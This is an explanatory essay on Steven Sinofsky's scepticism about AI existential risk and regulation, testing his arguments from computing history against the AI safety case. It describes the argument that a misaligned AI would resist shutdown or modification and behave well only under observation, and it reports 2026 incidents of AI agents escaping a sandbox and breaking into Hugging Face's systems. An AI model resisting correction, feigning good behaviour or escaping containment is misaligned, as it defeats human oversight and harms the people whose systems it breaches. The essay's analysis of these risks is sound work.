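# Steven Sinofsky's scepticism about AI existential risk and the AI safety movement

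## Who Sinofsky is and what he is arguing against

Steven Sinofsky is an American software executive and investor who once ran the Windows division at Microsoft and now works with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Since 2023 he has argued in essays and interviews that warnings of an AI catastrophe are speculation and a poor basis for policy. These warnings cover both existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and catastrophic risks, which are risks of very large harm short of extinction, such as mass deaths. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Sinofsky thinks governments have listened to them too readily.

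### A career in personal computing

Sinofsky argues from his experience building software. In Console's *Dev War Stories*, a podcast interview about his early years in the industry, he describes studying computer science and chemistry at Cornell, leaving graduate school with a master's degree and joining Microsoft in 1989, when it had about 3,000 people. Memory was so scarce that he measured each daily build of his first product in bytes. A trivial test program took 19,342 bytes, and a rise to 19,800 overnight would have been an emergency. Engineers of his generation then watched one hard limit after another disappear, and his later dislike of fixed numerical limits in AI rules owes a good deal to that experience.

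He went on to lead the development of Office and oversaw six major releases. In *When Microsoft Office Went Enterprise*, Sinofsky (2022) recalls how Office changed from a product for individual users into one that Microsoft sold to large organisations on multi-year contracts, which was lucrative but made the software harder to develop in ways nobody had foreseen. He then became president of the Windows division, where he was responsible for Windows 7 and Windows 8, and left the company in late 2012.

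In the Console interview he counts three changes of platform in his own career (the PC, Windows and the internet) and thinks AI has the same feel. "I feel like I'm ready for this," he says. His experience may prepare him only in part, because he left Microsoft in the year when neural networks trained on large sets of images began to win recognition contests by wide margins, so almost all his hands-on work was on software that people wrote line by line. But few of his opponents have shipped a product to hundreds of millions of people, or watched from the inside as regulators tried to deal with one.

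Sinofsky joined a16z in 2013 as a board partner. In CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz*, he says he will represent the firm on the boards of its portfolio companies but "will not be a full-time member of the firm". He still held the title in April 2026, according to a16z's *What Running Windows at Microsoft Taught Steven Sinofsky About Apple* (2026). The firm invests in AI companies and opposes much AI regulation. Its policy staff want rules for harmful uses of AI but none for the development of models. Sriram's *SB 1047 passes the CA house* describes the a16z investor Martin Casado as a leader of the fight against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large AI models. Sinofsky's conclusions are therefore convenient for the firm, which is a reason to check his premises but not to reject them.

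### The argument for precaution

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies in the public debate over AI. Some of AI's sharpest critics care far more about present harms such as discrimination than about extinction. The AI safety movement is united by a narrower argument about extinction. The best-known recent statement of that argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though many people in the movement accept the reasoning without being as certain as the title.

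The argument starts from the claim that AI may come to exceed human abilities across the board, which writers on the subject call superintelligence. Evolution built the human brain under tight limits on size and energy, and nothing suggests that it is the most capable thinking system possible. Software also has advantages over brains, because its owners can copy it, run it faster on better hardware and give every copy what one copy has learned. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, progress may speed up further.

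Engineers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour by hand. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure changes gradually until the network scores well on its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing something instead of crafting it. A system may score well because it pursues what its makers wanted, or because it pursues another goal that led to the same behaviour in training but will lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The pair's standard analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. The problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend is called alignment.

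Nobody can yet inspect a powerful model and establish what it will aim at in circumstances unlike its training. The argument depends only on this, but Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, thinks developers are getting further from being able to make that check. StationLM's *The Last Invention* quotes him as saying of AI systems, "If anything, we're understanding them less." That judgement is contestable, since a research field, interpretability, exists to work out what goes on inside trained networks.

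A wrong goal would matter little if people could always correct it. Safety advocates doubt that they could, drawing on an observation that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed around 2010. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to avoid shutdown and modification, and it might behave well under observation for the same reason. The argument doesn't require the system to hate people or be conscious. Operators can repair such behaviour in a system weaker than they are, but they may not get the chance if it outmatches them in planning, persuasion and technical skill. StationLM quotes Soares as saying that the end would most likely be "quite unceremonious" and almost boring.

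Safety advocates conclude from this that precautions must come first. Engineers usually learn from failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers improve the next design. That method works only if someone survives to make the repair. If the first grave failure of a superintelligent system left no survivors, the evidence regulators normally wait for would come too late. This is an argument for the precautionary principle, which holds that a possible grave harm justifies restrictions before anyone has shown that the harm is real.

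People who hold this argument differ on how much precaution to take. Metacast's *The AI Doomers* (2025) summarises an interview in which Leahy and Soares call for a global halt to the race to build more powerful AI. Others ask for testing before release, or for a promise to stop under stated conditions. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the AI division at Microsoft, Sinofsky's old company, believes that companies should not build any AI that they cannot align, as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported on 1 December. Like the argument above, Suleyman's rule places the burden of proof on the builder before anything is built.

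The argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in two chance that AI will come to outmatch people, the same chance that its goals will then differ from the intended ones in some way that matters, and the same chance that people will then fail to correct it. The chance of all three is one in eight, which almost everyone would think too high a risk to take with the human species. If each chance is one in ten instead, the chance of all three falls to one in a thousand. Much of the dispute is therefore about probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

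Surveys suggest that worry about AI risk is widespread among AI researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no tie to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because people who can build AI systems can't necessarily forecast their effect on civilisation. The question also combined extinction with a somewhat milder outcome. But the answers are evidence against treating the fear as a fringe belief.

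Even a high estimate of the risk would not settle policy by itself. One must also believe that the proposed precautions would lower the risk and do less harm than they prevent. In his 2023 writing, Sinofsky disputes this last claim most strongly, because he thinks the precautions would certainly reduce innovation to prevent a harm that nobody has observed.

The movement's most famous public document is a one-sentence statement that contains none of this reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Its signatories called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no policy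 or mechanism, which made it easy to sign but left sceptics with little to answer except the signatories' credentials.

### Effective altruism

Many of the people and much of the money behind AI safety work come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its members compare causes by how large the problem is, how neglected it is, and how much good an extra dollar or worker could do. Applied to charity, this method favoured cheap, effective measures such as malaria nets. Some members then reasoned that future generations could vastly outnumber the living, so even a small cut in the risk of extinction would be worth more than almost anything else, and they judged AI to be the largest such risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford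 philosopher and a founder of the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century at about one in ten. The two movements only partly overlap, since effective altruists also give heavily to global health and farm animal welfare, and many people who fear advanced AI have never been involved in effective altruism.

### What Sinofsky has written

Sinofsky's essays on AI began as a response to calls for regulation. In an early one, he complained that people rushing to write separate rules for AI overlooked how much regulation already applied to what software does. Sinofsky (2023) turned to the precautionary principle in *Regulating AI*, published on 15 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. He allowed that "No one wants to dismiss real risks", but asked whether talk of alignment reflected a new danger or only a wish to declare some very old worries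 real at last.

His main target was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed federal agencies to draw up standards and guidance for AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sinofsky's essay *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* attacked the order as premature and as a gift to the largest companies. The essay was out by 5 November, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023), in *Ian Betteridge*, noted a response to it.

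The later essays appear in Sinofsky's newsletter *Hardcore Software*. "From Typewriters to Transformers", published on 30 May 2025, presents AI as the next in a long line of tools. "The Illusion of Thinking", published on 8 June, praises a paper by Apple researchers about the limits of AI models that reason step by step. Sinofsky concluded from the paper that AI is not human and that describing it in human terms has done harm.

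Sinofsky wrote and spoke about policy several times between July and September 2026. On 23 July he defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Four days later a16z released a podcast episode subtitled "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet" (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, in *Steven Sinofsky*). "Armageddon by Anthropomorphism", on computer security and the most capable AI models, came out on 30 August, and "Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…" on 29 September. a16z also lists an undated episode with him titled "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate".

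Although Sinofsky is a firm critic, he has said little about existential risk itself. He has written no book or research paper on it, and most of his essays respond to current proposals. His 2023 essay on the executive order runs to several thousand words, but in it he gives no probability of catastrophe, does not discuss whether training might produce goals that nobody intended, and does not mention effective altruism. He writes of "doomsayers" and "alarmists", and he attributes a fear of discriminatory AI to the "AI alignment community", although that worry is more common among critics of present harms than among people who fear extinction. He was also unsure at the time whether AI would be the next great computing platform, so the essay should not be read as his verdict on the models of 2026. His social media adds little to this record because, according to his X profile, he keeps posts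 for only 90 days. By December 2026, anything he had posted there before early September was gone from his account.

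## Are past technologies a guide to the risk from AI?

Sinofsky's main reason for discounting the warnings about AI is that people gave similar warnings about earlier inventions in computing, governments did not act on them, and the results were good. He makes the case at greatest length in his November 2023 essay on President Biden's order, *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

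1. Microprocessors, databases and the internet all had critics who feared that they would do grave harm.
2. Governments regulated problems that had already appeared and left invention itself alone.
3. The fears mostly came to nothing, and the inventions did a great deal of good.
4. AI is at the same early stage now as those inventions were then.
5. Governments should therefore not restrict AI because of harms that people only fear.

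### Chips, databases and Trustworthy Computing

Sinofsky illustrates the second premise by imagining that officials in the 1970s had restricted computing out of fear. Someone worries that "electronic calculators" will do arithmetic faster than the best humans, so the government limits the speed of microprocessors or the size of the numbers they may compute. Someone else fears an all-knowing network, so the government limits how many computers may connect to it. In the third case, officials fear databases that hold more than any human could know. They let only IBM build large ones, and everyone else must stay under a set size or follow rules that no small company can afford. IBM also helps write the rules, a detail Sinofsky uses to make his charge of regulatory capture.

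Sinofsky thinks officials who set such limits tend to mistake a temporary feature of the hardware for something fundamental. The biggest spreadsheets once had 255 rows because early software used eight-bit numbers, and that limit was out of date within about five years. A regulator at the time might have concluded that people could not follow larger spreadsheets. Sinofsky sees the order's compute threshold of 10^26 operations as the same kind of mistake.

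Sinofsky's comparison with Trustworthy Computing comes from his own career at Microsoft, which began the security programme in the early 2000s, when the PC was about 20 years old and worms and viruses had done years of damage. He recalls that he and his colleagues were dealing with known failures when they discussed what limits to build into Windows and Office. He says a 1990 rule that all software must accept security updates would have been impossible to follow, because most PCs had no connection and patching was "a hit-or-miss activity at best". He judged the AI of 2023 to be about as mature as the PC of 1990, and thought that requiring it always to give trustworthy answers would be like requiring 1990 software to be free of bugs. He expected more invention to solve this problem.

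He supports the third premise mainly with evidence about jobs. Many people expected the PC to put typists and bookkeepers out of work, but he says that word processors and spreadsheets instead led to far more people doing such tasks, with better skills. This is a fair example of a mistaken forecast, but it concerns employment, and he offers no comparable example involving a feared catastrophe.

He has kept to the argument while AI has changed a great deal. On 13 July 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported that prominent economists and tech executives were calling for a new regulatory approach to AI. Two weeks later, in the podcast episode "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet", Sinofsky and colleagues discussed what history can teach about technological revolutions. According to a16z's summary, he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, and that existing laws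 may already cover many of the risks. The summary lists the "precautionary principle" among the topics but quotes nothing he said about it. The phrase had also become part of the firm's vocabulary. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z's McCune (2025) accused policymakers of praising entrepreneurs while proposing laws that would make it impossible for them to compete.

In September 2026 Sinofsky turned to encryption, which is a better precedent than microprocessors because the US government did restrict it. For years the government treated strong encryption as a weapon under export law, and in the 2023 essay Sinofsky suggests that secure online commerce might not exist if it had not backed down. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, summarises the 2026 essay as a history of attempts to control a core technology, followed by abuse of the controls, and concludes that rules written before people agree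 on how a technology fails "tend to lock the wrong fix in place".

### Testing the history

Sinofsky's first premise is poorly supported. He says that universities debated the existential risk from computers, but his examples are works of fiction: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Star Trek* and Asimov's robot stories. The warnings about AI come from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies that build it. These people may be wrong, but the failed predictions of fiction writers are not much evidence that they are.

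Molecular biology in the 1970s is a closer parallel. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to halt certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, although no such experiment had hurt anyone. They agreed on containment rules the next year at a conference at Asilomar, California, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The hazards turned out to be smaller than feared, the agency relaxed its rules within a few years, and the biotechnology industry flourished. Sinofsky could count this as another false alarm, but the scientists also acted on a fear before seeing any harm, and doing so did not set the field back much.

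Governments regulated computing too. Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, points out that the federal government imposed restrictions on two companies in 1956, the year the Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name. That year's antitrust settlements bound IBM and AT&T, and AT&T had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other firms. The settlements dealt with existing monopolies, so they fit Sinofsky's claim that governments regulated known problems. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 fits it less well. It required a licence for any computerised register of personal data, which is close to the database rule that Sinofsky presents as absurd. Sweden later loosened the system because it was cumbersome, but the system did not stop the country from building a software industry.

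The third premise has a selection problem, because he chose three inventions already known to have turned out well. Public health scientists warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, and governments took about half a century to start removing it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its maker had not shown that it was safe. Doctors in other countries soon traced thousands of severe birth defects to the drug. Some past alarms were right and others were wrong, and a list of the false ones can't show how often alarms are false.

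Sceptics can cite a false alarm from within AI. Martin Casado, Sinofsky's colleague at a16z, recalls in Fortune (2024) that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models are now available. He wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This standard is more careful than Sinofsky's because regulators can use it to decide what evidence to look for. But GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page, so its harmlessness is little evidence about the safety of much more capable systems.

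The British technology writer Ian Betteridge disputes the second premise. In a passage that Nick Heer quotes in Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky's Post on Regulating A.I*, Betteridge points out that nobody may run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city or do experimental chemistry in a garage. He thinks these rules are entirely justified, even though they stifle innovation. His examples show that governments do sometimes regulate how people invent things, but they don't quite refute Sinofsky, because people had seen explosions and radiation sickness before most of these rules existed. Sinofsky also draws the opposite lesson from nuclear technology, complaining that the government kept its warheads and stood in the way of nuclear power. Both men have a point, so the nuclear case cannot settle the argument about AI.

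His thought experiments also differ from the rule he was attacking. A cap on microprocessor speed would have banned faster chips, whereas the 2023 order allowed models of any size and required developers above the compute threshold only to report their training runs and safety test results. Sinofsky may be right that reporting requirements grow into heavier regulation, but that is a prediction about politics that needs its own evidence.

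### The cost of waiting

Heer, a Canadian blogger, accepts more of Sinofsky's case than Betteridge does. In Pixel Envy's *Managing 'A.I.' Risks* he agrees that rules for a young industry will slow its growth and that an executive order was the wrong way to make them. But he notes that Sinofsky had criticised the patchwork of state privacy laws that emerged after internet companies had become giants. If governments wait, any company that can afford to write the laws will do so, which Heer thinks is worse. Social scientists call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described in 1980 how nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and how it has become hard to change by the time they are plain.

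Legislators have the example of social media in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified to the US Senate in 2023, reports in *Controlling AI* (Marcus 2023) that senators acknowledged having been too slow to deal with it. Sinofsky's history of computing stops before social media.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay on the site fast.ai, argues that people should not rush to regulate advanced AI, because they will not truly understand its effects until they create it and the rules could do more harm than the technology. Some leading advocates of safety rules accept part of this. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned against drawing lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect" (quoted in Lawfare). The two sides disagree about what to do in the meantime. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulation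 in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Sinofsky's argument from history gives little reason to oppose that, because a government can gather information and hire experts without limiting what anyone invents.

Waiting may not keep the government out of AI, either. In July 2026, after abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). By October he was saying that AI is less regulated than a carton of milk (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*). The comparison is awkward for Smith because governments wrote strict rules for milk after contaminated milk had killed many children. Sinofsky recommends the same sequence for AI, with regulation following harm.

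In *The case for a little AI regulation*, Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, restates the critics' view with an analogy that he admits is too glib. He imagines that someone has just invented the hammer. The government could license every buyer, or it could let anyone buy one, outlaw assault and pay for police. The second policy works because most people use hammers to build things. Newton nonetheless favours some early rules for AI, and he had judged Biden's order to be gentle and largely on the industry's own terms. The second policy is enough for hammers because one attacker can hurt only a few people before the police arrive. Safety advocates dispute that the worst misuse or failure of AI would be so limited.

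### When there is no second attempt

Trustworthy Computing succeeded because Microsoft's customers were still there to install the repaired software. The safety advocates' main reply to Sinofsky, which also underlies their case for precaution, is that extinction would leave nobody to make repairs. His argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that the first serious failures of AI will be small enough to recover from.

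A long record of survival can't establish that premise, because any society that can look back on its history has survived its technologies, whether the danger was tiny or it was lucky. Near misses would be more informative. There were several with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but microprocessors and databases caused none of that kind by themselves, which is some evidence that those inventions were safe. Advanced AI might leave less time to notice a near miss. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a powerful system that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says the physical world might slow it down.

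The reply has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a set of precautions would delay useful AI by a year, and that the delay would cost two million lives because medical advances arrived later. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only those now alive, the precautions are worth their cost if

(reduction in the chance of extinction) × 8 billion > 2 million,

which means a reduction of more than 1 in 4,000. The threshold is so low because the possible loss is so large.

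It is hard to know whether the precautions would achieve it, because nobody has measured what share of the risk any policy would remove. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting nearer events. If the precautions removed a tenth of the risk, they would save 24 million lives on average by the specialists' estimate and about 3 million by the superforecasters', so both groups should accept them. If they removed only a hundredth, they would save 2.4 million or about 300,000, so the specialists should still narrowly accept them, but the superforecasters should refuse.

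Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think estimates of the probability of extinction by AI should not guide policy. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they compared these estimates with ones that have a firmer basis. Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and the record of craters. Extinction by AI has no similar past events to count and no tested theory, so forecasters have only their personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable about very rare events, because it would take an enormous number of forecasts to tell a true 1% from a true 0.01%.

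The pair later set out a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI's abilities leap ahead too quickly for society to respond, so they see little use in planning for a world far beyond what they can foresee. They say the essay states a worldview rather than defends a proposition. Their premise would help Sinofsky's argument, because if AI spreads slowly, there will be time for failures to happen and be repaired.

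Safety advocates can answer that a probability isn't zero just because nobody can measure it. Someone who rejects the precautions in the example is assuming that they would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 4,000, which nobody has measured either. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know that the risk is negligible, but it is a weaker argument for any particular policy. The same reasoning could support expensive measures against any imaginable catastrophe, and a badly chosen precaution might raise the risk. In his 2023 essay, Sinofsky says that people who claim to have enough evidence of existential risk should take it to Congress and let democracy judge it.

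### Two claims from 2023

Sinofsky wrote that, however fast people believed AI was advancing, it was not matching the exponential rates of microprocessors, data storage or the early web. In the next paragraph he argued that nobody had a reliable measure of AI's capabilities or of how fast they were changing. The second claim undermines the first, because without such a measure he could not have known that AI was advancing more slowly.

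The first was doubtful even then. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) had estimated that the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, whereas the number of transistors on a chip, the quantity in Moore's law, doubled about every two years. More computation does not necessarily produce more ability, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has since found rapid exponential growth in ability too. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The length was around five minutes for GPT-4, a leading model when Sinofsky wrote, and about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and developers have released stronger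 models since.

His second claim has held up better. METR's figures come mostly from well-defined software tasks that a computer can grade, and an employer can't leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. By February 2026 the tasks had also become too easy for the best models, so METR could say only that the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 probably lay between 6 and 98 hours. Even the low end implies a doubling about every six months since GPT-4. The measure is therefore good enough to show exponential progress, but too rough to establish exactly how capable the newest models are. This pace also weakens the fourth premise, because the PC had about two decades of failures before Trustworthy Computing, and Sinofsky has not said when AI's early stage will end.

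Sinofsky's remark that AI had "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems" was wrong when he made it. A few lines earlier he had mentioned AI products that had been on the market for less than a year, and OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Pixel Envy's Heer pointed to companies that were already selling access to biased models. Sinofsky also praised the safety of San Francisco's driverless cars. Days earlier, California had suspended the permits of one operator, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. That was a problem with a product in use, though one crash doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

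By 2026 the problems included failures to contain AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. LawAI (2026) records that within a few weeks that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures of this kind. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that US officials who had mocked safety concerns had already moved to "something that resembles a mild panic" over a new model's hacking abilities.

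These failures were repairable, so they do not show that an irreversible one is likely. The response so far also partly follows the sequence Sinofsky prefers. *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (Harvard Law Today, 2026) reports that scholars at a November forum considered how government should respond to the Hugging Face attack. Australia plans to require companies to report AI breaches and to create a regulator, according to a Reuters headline in the programme notes for Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*. Sinofsky can no longer argue that regulators have only imagined problems to work from, though he can still argue, as Neely does, that existing laws on computer misuse and negligence cover what the agents did.

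## Is AI a tool or something that can act against people?

Sinofsky also thinks that people fear AI because they treat software as a person. A spreadsheet has no plans of its own, so if it does harm, somebody has misused it or built it badly. If AI is the same kind of thing, it makes no sense to worry that it will deceive people or seize power. Sinofsky made the point briefly in his 2023 essay on the executive order, in reply to President Biden's statement that the country could harness AI for justice, security and opportunity: "Technology does not do these things intrinsically. People do."

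### AI as the next tool

Sinofsky developed this idea in *232. From Typewriters to Transformers*, written in May 2025 after a podcast debate about whether truth would survive AI. "AI is a tool," he writes, and each new tool lets people do a job without attending to the layer beneath it. Programmers call this abstraction. When he started university in 1983, most students wrote by hand and then typed. The faculty feared that students who drafted on a word processor would never learn to write, so they planned to compare them with students who wrote by hand. Then Apple launched the Macintosh and pushed it onto campuses, and the comparison no longer mattered. He was also among the first computer science students who could skip physics and electrical engineering, and some people predicted that these students would never truly understand computers. Sinofsky thinks today's worries about AI, including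 those about artificial general intelligence, are "dressed-up ways of resisting change".

He adds that much of the worry comes from writers because AI challenges them most directly. That may explain some of the essays about students who can't write, but not the warnings from people who build AI and stand to gain from its spread.

Sinofsky anticipates the objection that some tools are dangerous enough to need scrutiny before people fully understand them. He answers that change will happen before everyone agrees. This is probably right as a forecast of how fast people will adopt AI, but it does not address whether AI is dangerous, as some tools are. Governments license people who handle explosives, for example.

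Sinofsky also compares AI to a nail gun. A carpenter who uses one still understands roofing, and Sinofsky says he knows what his computer is doing without flipping the bits himself. That confidence was justified for earlier layers of software because they followed exact rules. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, has to preserve what the code specifies, and an engineer can check whether it has. No comparable rule connects an English request to what a language model does with it. One reader replied under the essay that a typewriter is reliable and AI is not. But unreliability alone would only make AI a poor tool, whereas safety advocates claim that it might competently pursue something nobody asked for.

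### Apple's puzzles

Nine days later Sinofsky (2025), in *233. "The Illusion of Thinking"*, praised a paper of that name by researchers at Apple. In the essay's public preview he objects to describing AI in human terms and jokes that "Clippy walked so today's AI could run." The design of Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office in the late 1990s, drew on work by the Stanford researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who had found that people apply social rules to machines. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one. Sinofsky is right that people see minds in software on very little evidence.

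The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually increase: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, a river crossing and a block-stacking task. A simulator checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain point both kinds failed almost completely. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote more, then began to write less, although they were still well below their limit on output length.

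In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player must first move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves therefore follows the rule

M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

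Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The table assumes that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | about 1,300 |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

Hitachi Vantara's *AI Is Magic Sort Of* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to six disks when it used reasoning, but only three when it didn't. Leading models solved the seven-disk version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disk version. They did no better when the researchers gave them the solution method in advance.

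Critics soon disputed the collapse. Fudzilla's *Apple's AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) describes "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a reply by Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Lawsen objected that the longest answers could not fit within the models' output limits. He was right about 15 disks, since the limit was around 64,000 tokens, but this can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer is short.

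Small slips that add up over a long answer don't explain those failures either. A model that solves seven disks 80% of the time, and makes errors at a constant rate per move, should still solve eight about 64% of the time, so there must be another cause. One possible cause, from Lawsen's account, is that a model sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that it was keeping the answer short. He also pointed out that the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve river crossings that had no solution. He was right about that error, but the models had already failed at a solvable crossing that takes only 11 moves.

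Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the Apple paper's results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), though he granted that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was less impressed, and in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* he saw the paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to expose such models' failings.

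Later systems have passed this specific limit. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, by writing proofs in ordinary language. That November Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing, a system must average no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. They reached that standard by giving fresh copies of a small model the rule for choosing each move and letting the copies vote. This doesn't refute the Apple paper, because people supplied the method and divided up the work. But engineers can evidently build a reliable system from unreliable parts, so a single model's weakness is a poor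 guide to what a whole system can do.

Marcus's article also cites work that supports Sinofsky better than the puzzles do. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has found that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what the model does, and he thinks people are too quick to call it thinking. Safety advocates can also use this finding, because if the written reasoning is unreliable, supervisors cannot count on it to learn why a model acted as it did.

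M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, praised Sinofsky's essay for its critique of comparing AI with human thought. But in *Reasoning About the Reasoning of Reasoning Models*, he suspected the essay was attacking a straw man, because few people claim that reasoning models reason as humans do.

A reader's comment on Sinofsky's 2023 essay quotes a deeper doubt about AI from the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch said that nobody has "the slightest clue" how to make a machine with general intelligence, and that more data will not produce one. He expects the breakthrough to come from a single idea, comparable to natural selection in the study of life. Sinofsky does not make this argument in the essay. Even if Deutsch is right, the risk remains, because a system that lacked whatever he thinks is special about people might still outdo them at planning or at breaking into computers.

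### Goals without a mind

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, makes a sharper version of the anthropomorphism argument. In *When it Comes to AI*, he compares people who fear AI to ancient people who explained lightning as the work of gods, then reacted to that story by making sacrifices to prevent it. He recommends looking at what is inside the system.

That is good advice, and people can argue for precaution while following it. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state the worry without referring to feelings or consciousness. They say that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity. Having a "goal" here can mean only that a system selects actions by their likely results and finds another route when somebody blocks the first one. A chess program does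 this. It moves its queen out of danger without feeling fear, and an opponent who ignores this because the program is only software will lose.

The systems that worry safety advocates could act on much more of the world than a chess program, which can act only on the board. Amodei expects powerful AI to complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, and to control laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. He compares it to a smart employee. Sinofsky dislikes that sort of language, but anyone can test whether a system does such tasks without accepting the comparison. A carpenter using a nail gun chooses where every nail goes, whereas an AI agent may make thousands of choices between the request and the result.

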